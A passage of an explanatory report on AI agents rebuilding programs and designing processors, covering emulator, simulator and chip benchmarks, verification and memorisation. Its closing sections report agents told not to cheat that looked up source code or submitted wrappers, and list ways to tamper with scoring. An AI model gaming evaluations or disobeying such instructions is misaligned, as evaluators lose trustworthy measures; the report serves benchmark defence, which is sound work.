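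A second benchmark, GBA Eval, asks for an emulator of the Game Boy Advance. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Introducing GBA Eval* (2026) that the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same gameplay. The benchmark replays recorded button presses in both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, an established emulator, and compares every frame. Epoch AI notes that these replays count for more of the score than the separate tests of hardware behaviour and sound.

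This comparison is very sensitive to timing. Suppose a game decides where an enemy appears by counting the frames until the player presses Start. If the agent's emulator takes one frame too long to start up, the count is one lower when the recorded press arrives. The enemy then appears somewhere else, so this one error may cause many later frames to differ.

### A circuit simulator in 43 days

*Building an Open-Source Verilog Simulator with AI* (Ahle, 2026) describes how one engineer at Normal Computing, which builds AI software for chip design, used agents to write a circuit simulator. The project started from CIRCT, an open-source toolkit that could read circuits written in the Verilog language but had no practical way to run them. In 43 days the agents added 580,430 lines, including tests and tools for proving properties of circuits. The engineer set goals and reviewed the results. Many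 features worked after three to five attempts, but some took more than 20.

The simulator ran a public collection of test programs for communication protocols such as SPI and JTAG. According to Ahle, no other open-source simulator could even compile one of them. He also reports that CIRCT scored 73% on a suite that checks compliance with the language standard, compared with 94% for the free simulator Verilator. He doesn't make clear whether the 73% includes the agents' work.

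Like Carlini's compiler, the simulator is very slow. Ahle says it takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as its competitors. This is partly because it can handle events at any moment, whereas Verilator gains speed by assuming that everything important happens when the circuit's clock ticks.

### When is an approximate answer correct?

In graphics, an exact match can be the wrong standard. In August, Huang and colleagues used Genesis, the harness that built the jcc compiler, to write a program that draws a browser's 3D graphics without a graphics chip. The program passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages of the official conformance tests. However, only 16 of 38 chosen scenes matched their reference images, where a match meant that fewer than 0.1% of the pixels differed noticeably. Some of those images were poor references. In one scene, the browser's own renderer differed from the reference image in about 22%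 of the pixels but from the new program's image in only 0.05%.

Scientific simulators have a similar problem with rounding. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits and round off the rest, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Testers therefore often compare results by relative error, which is the difference divided by the size of the numbers. If the original gives a star's central temperature as 15,000,000 degrees and the copy gives 15,000,003, the relative error is 3 divided by 15,000,003, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The copy would pass with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but fail with one of 10⁻⁸.

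Relative error is misleading near zero. If one program calculates that a rare element makes up 1 × 10⁻²⁰ of a star and another calculates 2 × 10⁻²⁰, the results differ by half of the larger value, though the difference hardly matters. Tests can avoid this problem by also accepting any difference below a small fixed amount.

In some systems, tiny differences grow until the results are completely different. In one simple model, next year's animal population is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is this year's population as a share of the maximum. Two programs both start at 0.3, but one rounds each result to four decimals and the other to three.

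| Year | Rounded to four decimals | Rounded to three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.0227 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.3233 | 0.341 |
| 8 | 0.4372 | 0.363 |
| 10 | 0.0622 | 0.278 |

Both programs apply the rule correctly, but by year 10 one predicts more than four times the population of the other. With 16 digits, a gap that large takes about 50 years to appear, because the difference roughly doubles each year. It then makes more sense to compare statistics, such as the population averaged over many thousands of years, which should be close to 0.5 in both programs.

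Two other checks don't need a reference program. One is whether conserved quantities stay constant. For example, a simulated chemical reaction in a sealed container should end with the same total mass it started with. The other is whether the error shrinks as expected when the simulation is repeated with smaller time steps. Suppose the exact share of a decaying substance left after one unit of time is 0.3679. The simplest method gives 0.3487 with 10 steps and 0.3585 with 20, so halving the step size roughly halves the error. If the error had stayed the same, the program would probably have a bug.

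### Rewriting part of a star simulator

MESA is a widely used Fortran program that simulates how stars evolve. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues had Genesis rewrite 13 of its modules in Rust. Including tests, the Fortran modules have 139,414 lines and the Rust version has 89,946. The work used 272 agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, took 33 hours, and cost $10.64.

Huang and colleagues compared the two versions on six calculations. They reduced each output to a checksum, a single number that summarises the results, and set a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

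| Calculation | Speedup in Rust | Relative difference in checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear burning | 1.55 times | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Looking up the properties of hot gas | 1.60 times | None |
| Looking up how gas blocks light | 1.98 times | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Interpolating in a two-dimensional table | 1.58 times | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Simulating a chemical reaction | 5.30 times | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Solving equations by Newton's method | 6.87 times | None |

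The speedups are medians of 25 runs, and the smaller ones are uncertain. In a separate batch of 40 runs, nuclear burning was only 1.23 times as fast in Rust as in Fortran, and on a busy machine the Rust version was once slower.

A checksum can also hide errors. The one for the chemical reaction adds up the amounts of three substances over 50 simulations, and since mass is conserved, the total should be 50. A program that converted far too much of the first substance into the third would still get 50. Huang and colleagues checked each substance separately against a high-accuracy solution and found small errors, but they used two other solvers from the Rust code, so these checks don't show that the solver in the speed comparison gets each amount right.

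The most informative check tested interpolation, which estimates values between the entries of a table. The Rust results differed from old Fortran results by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, a large gap for 16-digit arithmetic. The Fortran code kept some intermediate values to only about seven digits. When the same calculation used 16 digits throughout, it matched the Rust version to the last bit. The rewrite was more precise than the original, and the testers allowed the difference.

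The rewrite can't yet simulate the life of a star, because the agents' task left out the part of MESA that does this. The task also left out the code for pairs of stars and the complete library of nuclear reactions. Coverage is uneven even within the 13 modules. The two modules that describe how hot gas behaves and how it blocks light have 45,894 lines, a third of the Fortran. Their Rust versions have 3,005 lines, not counting tests, and cover only selected functions.

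One test simulated nuclear burning at 6.6 billion degrees, but the Rust table of gas properties stops at about 160 million, so the program used the values for 160 million. Huang and colleagues present this as a test of whether the modules exchange data correctly, and it provides little evidence about whether the physics is right at 6.6 billion degrees.

### A model of the early universe

Cosmologists use programs called Boltzmann solvers to predict patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (March 2026), Mishra-Sharma describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a new solver. He works at Anthropic and knew the field only in outline. The solver had to be differentiable, meaning it also computes how each result changes when an input changes. This makes fitting a theory to observations much faster.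 Experts had already built differentiable solvers with fewer features, typically over months or years.

The reference program was CLASS, one of the two standard solvers. Mishra-Sharma set a target of matching it to within 0.1% because that is about how closely CLASS and the other standard solver, CAMB, agree. This tolerance is sensible, since a stricter one would require closer agreement than experts get from the programs they already trust.

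Mishra-Sharma mostly used a single agent, rather than many in parallel as Carlini had, because each stage of a Boltzmann solver depends on the one before. A small error in calculating how the first atoms formed, for example, shifts every later result. The agent compared its intermediate results with those from CLASS to find where the two programs began to differ. It also kept notes on failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. Mishra-Sharma worked out the plan with Claude beforehand and then checked in occasionally.

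After a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its main outputs. The target was 0.1%, and Mishra-Sharma doesn't say the solver met it. In some conditions the agreement was too poor for real use, and he says the program isn't ready for production.

For a while, the agent tested only one set of values for the universe's properties, such as how much matter it contains, so the agent would have missed any fault that appears only with other values. It also spent hours on bugs that, in his view, a cosmologist would have spotted immediately.

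An expert can apparently save a lot of that time. *The Payne Zero Project I* (2026) describes rewriting an established set of programs that calculate the light a star gives off. Attempts that began in 2024 could translate single files but lost the logic that connected them. Careful translation became practical in December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. Going beyond a literal translation still depended on an astronomer who knew from long experience with the original code what data to keep in memory and which parts could run in parallel. Some of the agents' experiments failed, including a new way to model a star's atmosphere. The paper concludes that current agents "still require close domain guidance".

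## Can AI design a processor?

In December 2025, an AI system turned a 219-word description of a simple processor into a chip layout in 12 hours. Part of this work resembles writing an emulator or a compiler, because a processor starts as source code and an agent can check its behaviour against a simulator. But the code then has to become a physical chip that runs at its intended speed, and nobody can correct the chip after it is made.

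### From a description to a chip

A processor's specification lists the instructions it must carry out, its connections to memory and its target speed. Engineers turn this into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the hardware. For example, the line `count <= count + 1` can describe a circuit that adds one to a stored number at every tick of a clock. Unlike most software, which runs one step at a time, a circuit described by a thousand such lines does all thousand additions at every tick.

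Engineers test the RTL in a simulator. A synthesis tool then translates it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A gate is a tiny circuit that computes something simple, such as whether both its inputs are 1.

Physical design gives every gate and wire a position. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Engineers first decide where the large blocks go and plan the power supply. Software then places the gates, builds the network that carries the clock signal to the registers, and routes the remaining wires through several layers of metal. A poor early choice can make a later stage impossible, so engineers often have to go back to earlier stages.

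Sign-off checks come last. They test whether the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist, whether signals arrive on time, and whether the layout obeys the factory's rules, such as the minimum distance between wires. These checks don't show that the processor works correctly. If the RTL subtracts where it should add, a layout that does the same will pass. The finished layout goes to the factory as a GDSII file, which holds the shapes the factory needs. This step is called tape-out.

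### Why timing is hard

At every clock tick, each register stores whatever value has reached it. That value has to travel from other registers through gates and wires, and settle before the tick. The processor designed in 12 hours has a clock speed of 1.48 GHz, so its ticks are about 0.68 nanoseconds apart, roughly the time light takes to travel 20 centimetres.

Suppose one path takes 0.9 nanoseconds. At 1.48 GHz, its register could store a value that is still changing, causing errors. This path limits the whole chip to about 1.1 GHz, even if all the others take half as long. An engineer can add a register in the middle, so that each half takes roughly 0.45 nanoseconds. But the result then arrives one tick later, and every part that uses it has to allow for the delay.

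The delay also depends on the length of the wires, which nobody knows exactly until the layout is done. A design can look fast enough as RTL but turn out too slow as a layout. In a process called timing closure, the engineers then change the code, which changes the layout and may slow down a different path.

### Design Conductor

Design Conductor, a system from the start-up Verkor, designed the 12-hour processor, and Verkor published the results in March 2026. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) print the full request in *Design Conductor*. The request was for a core called VerCore that uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute. The core must have a five-stage pipeline (fetch an instruction, decode it, execute it, access memory and store the result), with up to five instructions in progress at once. It has a target speed of 1.6 GHz and must average at most 1.5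 clock cycles per instruction. Within those limits, it should score as high as possible on CoreMark, a small speed test for processors.

Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal and had other agents review it by tracing instructions through the pipeline one cycle at a time. It then wrote each module with its own tests, and moved on only when those tests passed. After joining the modules, it ran test programs on the simulated core and on Spike, an established RISC-V simulator, and compared the values they stored. Agents also use this method, called differential testing, to check software.

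In one test, the core should have written the third value to register 2, but it wrote to register 5. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table and searched it with Python. It found that when the program jumped to a new address, the core had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it.

After the test programs passed, Design Conductor used the open-source OpenROAD tools to produce a layout, read the timing reports and revised the RTL. A jump can waste one or two clock cycles, depending on how early the core calculates the destination. Calculating it earlier adds logic to one stage and lengthens that stage's slowest path. The agent built both versions through to GDSII and found that the core could still meet timing with the earlier calculation.

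When the core was too slow, the agent began adding pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause. It sometimes read RTL as if it were software, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. This doesn't follow, because a single line can describe a large, slow multiplier. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using the timing reports, but used more tokens as a result. When the request didn't include the limit on cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor.

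The final core reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this with a 2011 Intel Celeron laptop processor. The comparison overstates VerCore's performance, because CoreMark is small and makes few demands on memory. The layout also uses ASAP7, which Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* describes as an academic design kit. No factory makes chips with it, so VerCore would need a new layout before anyone could manufacture it.

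The paper's title calls the core "Linux-capable", which may be true of a specially adapted Linux but not of the usual one. VerCore supports the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication, but not division. The standard Linux kernel for RISC-V also relies on division and on atomic instructions, which change a value in memory without letting anything interrupt. It normally needs hardware that gives each program its own protected memory too. None of these are in the request, and the paper doesn't report starting Linux. According to Tom's Hardware, Verkor says the core can run a variant of uClinux, a version of Linux for processors without memory protection, in simulation. A compiler can replace the missing division instruction with a short routine.

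It is unclear how many tokens the run used. Tom's Hardware says it took "many tens of billions of tokens", but in Verkor's paper that phrase describes what chip design requires in general. Even 20 billion tokens in 12 hours would be about 460,000 a second, so the run probably used far fewer unless very many agents worked at once. Krishna and colleagues stopped the run at a token count they don't disclose.

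Leading-edge chips take 18 to 36 months, but they are vastly more complicated than VerCore, so comparing that time with VerCore's 12 hours would also be misleading. A chip designer who commented on the Tom's Hardware article thought one or two people could design a processor of VerCore's size. Verkor estimates that a production-ready chip would still need 5 to 10 human experts to guide the system, according to Tom's Hardware.

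### Larger designs

Open RISC-V cores are easy to find online, and some engineers suspected that the models behind Design Conductor had been trained on them. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this objection "specious", but the concern is reasonable because a five-stage core is a textbook design. The team's next project, an accelerator called VerTQ, is a better answer. In May, they reported that a new version of the system, running on models from April, had designed it, and that they knew of no existing hardware it could have copied.

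A language model stores data about the text it has already processed to avoid recomputing it. TurboQuant, a method from Google, compresses this data. Verkor gave the system the research paper, a software version of the method and about a page of instructions. 80 hours later, the system had designed a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units that stores the data in less than a quarter of the space and computes with it in compressed form.

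VerTQ is laid out for an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring can be reconfigured after manufacture. It runs at 125 MHz, a much easier target than VerCore's. Its estimated size as a conventional chip is 5.7 square millimetres.

The tokens for VerTQ cost 12 times as much as those for VerCore. Checking the design and closing timing used the most tokens. To save space, the system did some arithmetic at low precision, so its results differed slightly from those of the software version. The agents had to trace each difference to find out whether it was harmless rounding or a bug. One was a bug in a unit that computed exponentials too inaccurately. Verkor had too few simulation servers for a long test, so the only run through all 36 layers of a real language model covered 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Krishna and colleagues say they would like to test 32,000 tokens.

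A design from November went further towards a complete computer. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) started with a written description and had their agents build a minimal RISC-V processor, then a five-stage one with multiplication and division, which the agents combined with memory, a timer and connections for other devices. Nobody intervened after the start. Over 16 sessions, the agents fixed 12 recorded problems, including errors in the start-up program and repeated failures in the part that controls the chip's general-purpose pins. The first detailed wiring broke the layout rules 82,385 times, and seven rounds of rerouting removed all the violations.

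The finished layout has 224,181 cells (gates, registers and other small standard circuits) and passed every sign-off check. The 25 MHz timing target was easy to meet. It allows 40 nanoseconds between clock ticks, and the slowest path had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare. ChipOmni therefore shows that agents can coordinate the whole process for a small system, but VerCore is better evidence that they can make a circuit fast.

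Both projects used free, widely documented layout tools. Commercial chip designers mostly use expensive tools from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, and the evidence that AI can use those is less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested 11 models on 353 physical design problems. GPT-5.5 scored 80% on general knowledge and 73% on finding the causes of problems. But only 46% of its scripts for one of the two main commercial layout tools, and 42% for the other, were right on the first try.

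About 92% of the failed scripts used the correct command with the wrong arguments. An agent that can run the tool and read the error message should be able to fix many of these, so the scores probably underestimate what a good harness could do. In the full-flow tests, though, agents without extra help failed in the first stages, which suggests that a harness alone isn't enough. Agents given a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers completed layouts that met their timing targets and broke no layout rules, including one for a small RISC-V core, but much of the expertise came from the library.

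Agents may also do better if they start with a more software-like description of a circuit than RTL. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote such descriptions, used a compiler to produce the RTL, and then refined the result. Across 11 tasks, these designs ran on average 2.6 times as fast as designs that agents wrote directly in RTL.

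### Improving a processor on real hardware

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) describes a processor that agents developed on a physical FPGA board. A human set the goals, suggested major changes, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents handled the detailed design, the code and the tests. They started with a core that finished one instruction before beginning the next. The final version can handle up to three instructions at a time and execute them out of program order when that saves time.

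The new core scored 5.61 on CoreMark per megahertz of clock speed, compared with 1.36 for the starting design and a published 5.02 for NaxRiscv, a strong open-source core. VerCore's results work out to about 2.2, although differences in compilers and memory make the comparison rough. The new core uses more than twice as many FPGA logic units as NaxRiscv, however. NaxRiscv also has a slightly higher total score because it runs at a higher clock speed, though on a faster grade of chip.

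The board also exposed a problem that a short simulation had missed. The agents had changed how the core predicts which instructions come next, and the new version was faster in a test that ran CoreMark's workload 10 times. But over 8,000 repetitions, it needed 10% more clock cycles than the old one. It was slightly faster for the first 237 repetitions, then became slower and stayed slower.

An agent traced the slowdown to another part of the core. A processor that reorders instructions may read from memory before an older instruction has written the new value, and then has to repeat the read. The core used these repeats to determine which reads should wait. One setting made a read wait long enough that it never had to be repeated, and without a repeat the core never changed the setting. The answers were still correct, so a test of the output alone would not have found the problem.

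Testing the finished core on the FPGA board took 24.5 minutes, including the time to lay out the design, while running the same test in simulation took nearly four hours. Fast hardware tests let the agents reject a bad idea the same morning, which was possible only because an FPGA can be reloaded with a new design.

### Why chips need so much checking

When the Rust version of Bun turned out to have 19 new bugs, its developers could send users a corrected program. Software can sometimes work around a fault in a chip, but the circuit can't be changed after manufacture. A corrected chip needs new masks, the templates that a factory uses to print the circuit. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of one set for the newest processes at more than $30 million. They say that verification, which means checking a design before manufacture, often takes over half of the budget. *ChipBench* (2026) cites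 a ratio of between one and five verification engineers for each design engineer.

Tests can cover only a tiny part of what a circuit might do. Verkor's system also designed a unit that adds two 32-bit numbers, and tested it with 918,000 inputs. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, so the tests covered one in 20 trillion. Well-chosen tests still help a great deal, because many pairs exercise the same logic.

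A processor is harder still, because its response also depends on what it has stored. VerCore's main registers alone can hold more than 10²⁹⁸ combinations of values, and even long tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) is a hardware counterpart to ProgramBench in which agents rebuild circuits they can test only through the pins. Its hidden tests run for 37.3 million clock cycles in total, which a processor at VerCore's speed would complete in about 25 milliseconds.

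*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fault can go unnoticed in stored data. In its example, one part of a circuit saves a result and passes it to the next part. If the next part is briefly busy, the first saves the same result again, but the output at that step is still correct. The stored data is first wrong at step 2, but the circuit doesn't choose a wrong word until step 6, so a five-step test that checked only the chosen words would miss the fault.

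The benchmark asks agents to write RTL for circuits that run small language models. In November, Wang and colleagues reported 9,136 attempts by four agents. The researchers retested 69 designs that had passed every test, including hidden ones, using new inputs and conditions. Forty-five failed within the number of steps the original tests had required. Many agent-written designs that pass hardware benchmarks may therefore contain faults that would be very costly in a manufactured chip.

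More detailed feedback during the work helped agents a lot. Some agents learned only that an output was wrong, while others also learned which stored value had gone wrong first. The second group's success rate was 25 to 47 percentage points higher, and that group needed about half as many hours per accepted design. More than a third of attempts to speed up a working design ended without a correct one.

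Besides running tests, engineers write assertions, which are rules that must always hold, such as "never accept new data when the buffer is full". Software can sometimes prove that a rule holds in every state the circuit can reach, which no number of tests can do. Agents can write these rules, but not yet very well. In the *ChipOmni* paper, agents wrote assertions for 83 existing designs. A third of the assertions were false for their design, and together they caught only 18% of deliberately planted faults. Without ChipOmni's harness, the same model's assertions caught 10%.

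### Has anyone manufactured an AI-designed chip?

An AI-designed processor reached a factory before language models could design one. In 2023, Chinese researchers published a RISC-V processor called Enlightenment-1, which TechPowerUp calls "CPU-AI". It was taped out in a 65-nanometre process, several generations behind the leading edge, and runs at 300 MHz. According to an article shared by RISC-V (2023), the organisation behind the standard, the design took under five hours and performs about as well as Intel's i486, a processor from 1989.

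The researchers gave their program only examples of inputs and the outputs a processor should produce for them. From these it derived a huge logical function that maps inputs to outputs, and this function became the circuit. The method had little in common with an agent writing RTL, and it was unusual in relying on behaviour alone. It needs to be extremely accurate, because a processor carries out so many instructions that even one error in a billion would soon make it useless. TechPowerUp puts the accuracy standard for commercial processors at more than 99.99999999999%.

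ChatCPU is the closest known case to a manufactured processor designed by agents. Itoh and Kadomoto describe it as a 2024 system that used a language model to help design and check a RISC-V processor. Its developers reported a tape-out, which means that the design went to a factory, not that the chip worked. Tom's Hardware wrote that no AI-designed chip existed as physical silicon, but this conflicts with Itoh and Kadomoto's account and overlooks Enlightenment-1.

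Language models have also made small custom chips accessible to beginners. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students in eight groups used a chat assistant to design chips that produce a video signal. Every group had a design ready for tape-out within 90 minutes.

Commercial claims are more ambitious. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took their Jalapeño chip to tape-out in about nine months, but it's unclear how much of the design AI did. In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and checked an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, and the company says it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson. The analyst Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (2026) calls it "a prototype and a projection".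 That seems right, because the comparison with the Jetson depends on how fast Redwood would be as a manufactured chip.

*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor that supposedly does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional simple core. The figure falls to 3.83 on the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned for the processor. Both figures come from tests run before any chip existed.

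## How much of the success is memory or cheating?

Some engineers suspected that Verkor's first processor drew heavily on designs in its models' training data. The same suspicion applies to most of the software that agents have reproduced, because most of it is open source.

### The case for memory

For a popular program, a model's training data probably includes several versions of the source code, the tests, the manual and years of bug reports. The model may therefore be able to recall the source code from memory even when the task hides it. The source code shows how the program handles odd cases, which are the hardest part to discover by running it. If models succeed mainly by remembering such details, their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a company's private software.

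Researchers call this problem contamination, and it has already damaged benchmarks in which models fix bugs in existing projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models were better at naming the file that needed fixing on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, than on comparable tasks from elsewhere, and that they reproduced more of its code word for word. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark because of contamination. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, its headline scores excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation.

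A bug fix is often only a few lines long, though, so a model can memorise it far more easily than a 16,000-line program. Evidence about whole programs has to come from other tests.

### Comparing the new code with the original

The most direct test is to check whether the agent's code looks like the original. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this in October for 186 projects that agents had built from written specifications. The agents had no access to the internet or the original code, but each project was based on a public one.

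The comparison splits code into tokens, such as names and symbols, and checks whether each run of 12 consecutive tokens also appears in the original project. A file of 1,000 tokens has 989 such runs, so if 890 of them appear in the original, the overlap is 90%.

| Model | Projects solved | Over 50% overlap | Over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 projects | 10 projects | 98% |
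| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 0 | 0 | 33% |

An overlap of 98% can hardly be a coincidence, so some Claude models clearly recalled code from training. This recall helped them less than one might expect. Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on projects with over 50% overlap than on other projects, which on 25 projects amounts to two or three extra successes. For Opus 4.8 the difference was 5.3 points, and Fable 5 did slightly worse on the projects it seemed to remember. A model can recall most of a program and still fail a test because of one wrong line.

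The remembered projects may have been harder than the others, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment. A stricter check counts every success with more than 50% overlap as a failure. By a rough calculation, that would lower the success rate to about 57% for Opus 5 and about 55% for Fable 5. Most of their successes would still count, but both models would fall behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed little overlap on any project. Memory therefore can't explain most of the results on this benchmark, but it might explain which model ranked first.

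The method only detects copied text. If a model recalled a 1,000-token file but changed every twelfth token, no run of 12 would match, so the overlap would be zero. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that code can keep the logic of a training example while its wording and structure change, and that text comparisons then miss the leak. GPT-5.6 Sol's low overlap therefore rules out large-scale word-for-word copying, but Sol may still have remembered how the originals worked.

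Memory may also help more on other benchmarks than on E2E-SWE, whose specifications are meant to state everything the tests check. On ProgramBench, the agent has to discover the software's behaviour itself, so it would benefit more from remembering something like seqtk's undocumented `kfreq` subcommand.

Ding and colleagues also ran their 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark that grades programs with the original projects' own tests. These tests can depend on details that the description leaves out. Most of the models solved around 10% of the tasks, and only Fable 5 and Opus 5 did clearly better. Those two models also had the most overlap on E2E-SWE, so they may have filled in the missing details from memory. But the evidence is weak, because they are also the two strongest models on E2E-SWE, and Opus 4.8 had nearly as much overlap without doing clearly better than the rest.

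### What MirrorCode's screen found

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed to them.

That conclusion seems right, but the failures are weaker evidence for it than the successes on programs that passed the screen. A model is most likely to have memorised famous programs, which tend to be large. Memory could help a model reproduce part of such a program, and the model could still fail because of the program's size. The successes are imperfect evidence too, because a screen can miss remembered logic, just as the overlap measure does.

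Training on a program's code isn't enough for a model to reproduce it. In August, MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the first model Epoch AI had tested to solve Pkl, a configuration language, and a C preprocessor, which prepares C code for compiling. Earlier models had probably been trained on the same public code and failed anyway. This doesn't rule out memory, because newer models may have memorized more of their training data. On E2E-SWE, Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33% overlap, while Opus 4.8 reached 98%.

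Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private so that nobody can train a model on those tasks. This protects future scores from one kind of contamination, but it helps less if the three programs' source code is public.

### Forcing a change of language

A model that has memorised a program in Go can't simply copy it out if it has to write in another language. Having two languages on MirrorCode's leaderboard therefore helps limit the role of memory. The second is generally Ada, which is used mostly in aviation and defence and has much less public code than Go. SWE-AGI's use of MoonBit served a similar purpose.

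MINT Research, citing a post by Epoch AI, gives overall MirrorCode scores of 64% for Fable 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are leaderboard scores, they average the two languages equally, and a model that could work only in Go would score at most 50%. To reach 64%, Fable 5 would have had to solve at least 28% of the tasks in each language, so its success couldn't come only from reproducing remembered Go code. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20% could have come entirely from one language.

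Comparing a model's Go and Ada scores gives only limited evidence of whether it relied on memory. Similar scores would make word-for-word recall unlikely, but the model could still be translating code it remembers. A much lower Ada score wouldn't prove that memory had helped in Go, because a model trained on less Ada code would also make more ordinary mistakes in Ada.

In a related experiment on ProgramBench, where agents normally choose their own language, Yang and colleagues made the models use a different language from the original program's. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, as one would expect if they had been relying on memory. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the scores of the other four models hardly changed.

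The improvement suggests that the choice of language itself affects the score. Under the new rule, agents wrote 51% of their programs in Python, up from 36%, and Yang and colleagues think the rule may have pushed some models towards a language that suited them better. This effect could also hide the loss of help from memory in the GPT models, or explain the fall in the Claude models' scores. Before the rule, agents had already used a different language in half of their attempts, so the average change probably understates the rule's effect on the other half.

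Opus 4.6 appears in both experiments. Its score fell on ProgramBench, but it showed little overlap on E2E-SWE. The fall may therefore have come more from working in a less suitable language than from losing access to remembered text, though the two benchmarks set different tasks.

The size and structure of the code are also evidence against simple copying. Among the ProgramBench attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. The agents did not reproduce the originals whole, though they may have condensed code they remembered.

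### Recall and expertise

Some of what a model learns in training is general knowledge rather than contamination. A programmer who has written several compilers knows to split the work into parsing, optimisation and code generation, and knows which parts tend to go wrong. Using this knowledge to write another compiler wouldn't be cheating. Lattner recognised standard compiler concepts throughout the code that Carlini's agents wrote, but that doesn't mean the agents copied it from LLVM.

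Knowing how configuration languages usually work would help an agent rebuild one that a company had never published, while remembering Pkl's source code would help only with Pkl. Rein and the other developers of MirrorCode expect the abilities it measures to carry over to unseen programs, which assumes that models rely mostly on general knowledge.

In practice, memory of the source code is hard to distinguish from other knowledge, because both can lead to the same finished program. An agent might know that cal skips eleven days in September 1752 because it remembers the source code, has read about the British calendar, or has seen programmers joke about the command.

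One way to test for memory would be to change a well-known program so that it no longer matches any public version. Suppose someone moved the gap in cal's calendar from 1752 to March 1753. An agent that studied the executable carefully would copy the new gap, while one that relied on memory would put it back in 1752. If models did about as well on altered programs as on the originals, memory of specific code could not explain much of their success. Rebuilding software that has never been public would be an even better test, but fewer researchers have access to such software.

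### Cheating with the internet on

An agent with internet access can look up the source code instead of remembering it. To test how often this happens, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each attempt and checked whether the agent had found the source code online or submitted a wrapper, a small program that passes its input to the original program and returns the answer. An attempt counted as cheating if most of the judges thought it was.

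By this count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged attempts. GPT-5 mini cheated on only 1%, but this may be weak evidence of its honesty. It made about 15 calls per program in the main experiment, so it may have finished before looking for source code.

These percentages are rough because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models that cheated most. Some cases are probably hard to classify, such as when an agent opens a project's web page to read the manual and finds code there too. If one dissenting judge out of nine counts as disagreement, the figure understates how reliable the judging was. Still, a benchmark can't depend on judges who disagree this often, so Yang and colleagues block the internet in ProgramBench's normal runs.

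Blocking the internet leaves three main ways to cheat:

- An agent might wrap the original program. Epoch AI prevents this by copying the agent's code to a separate environment for scoring, where the original program doesn't exist. A wrapper then has nothing to call.
- It might store the answers to the tests it can see, but those answers are no use on the hidden tests.
- It might tamper with the scoring itself. On MirrorCode, the scoring runs outside the environment where the agent works, and simply compares the new program's recorded output with the original's.

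Building a program can also leave temporary files and downloaded libraries on the computer, and these might reveal how the program works. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues therefore copy only the finished executable into a fresh environment for the agent.

Epoch AI tested its defences by telling agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current harness. This is better evidence that the defences work than an absence of cheating in normal runs, where the agents may not have tried. A more capable agent might still succeed, and the defences do not affect what a model remembers.

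### Is it a clean room?

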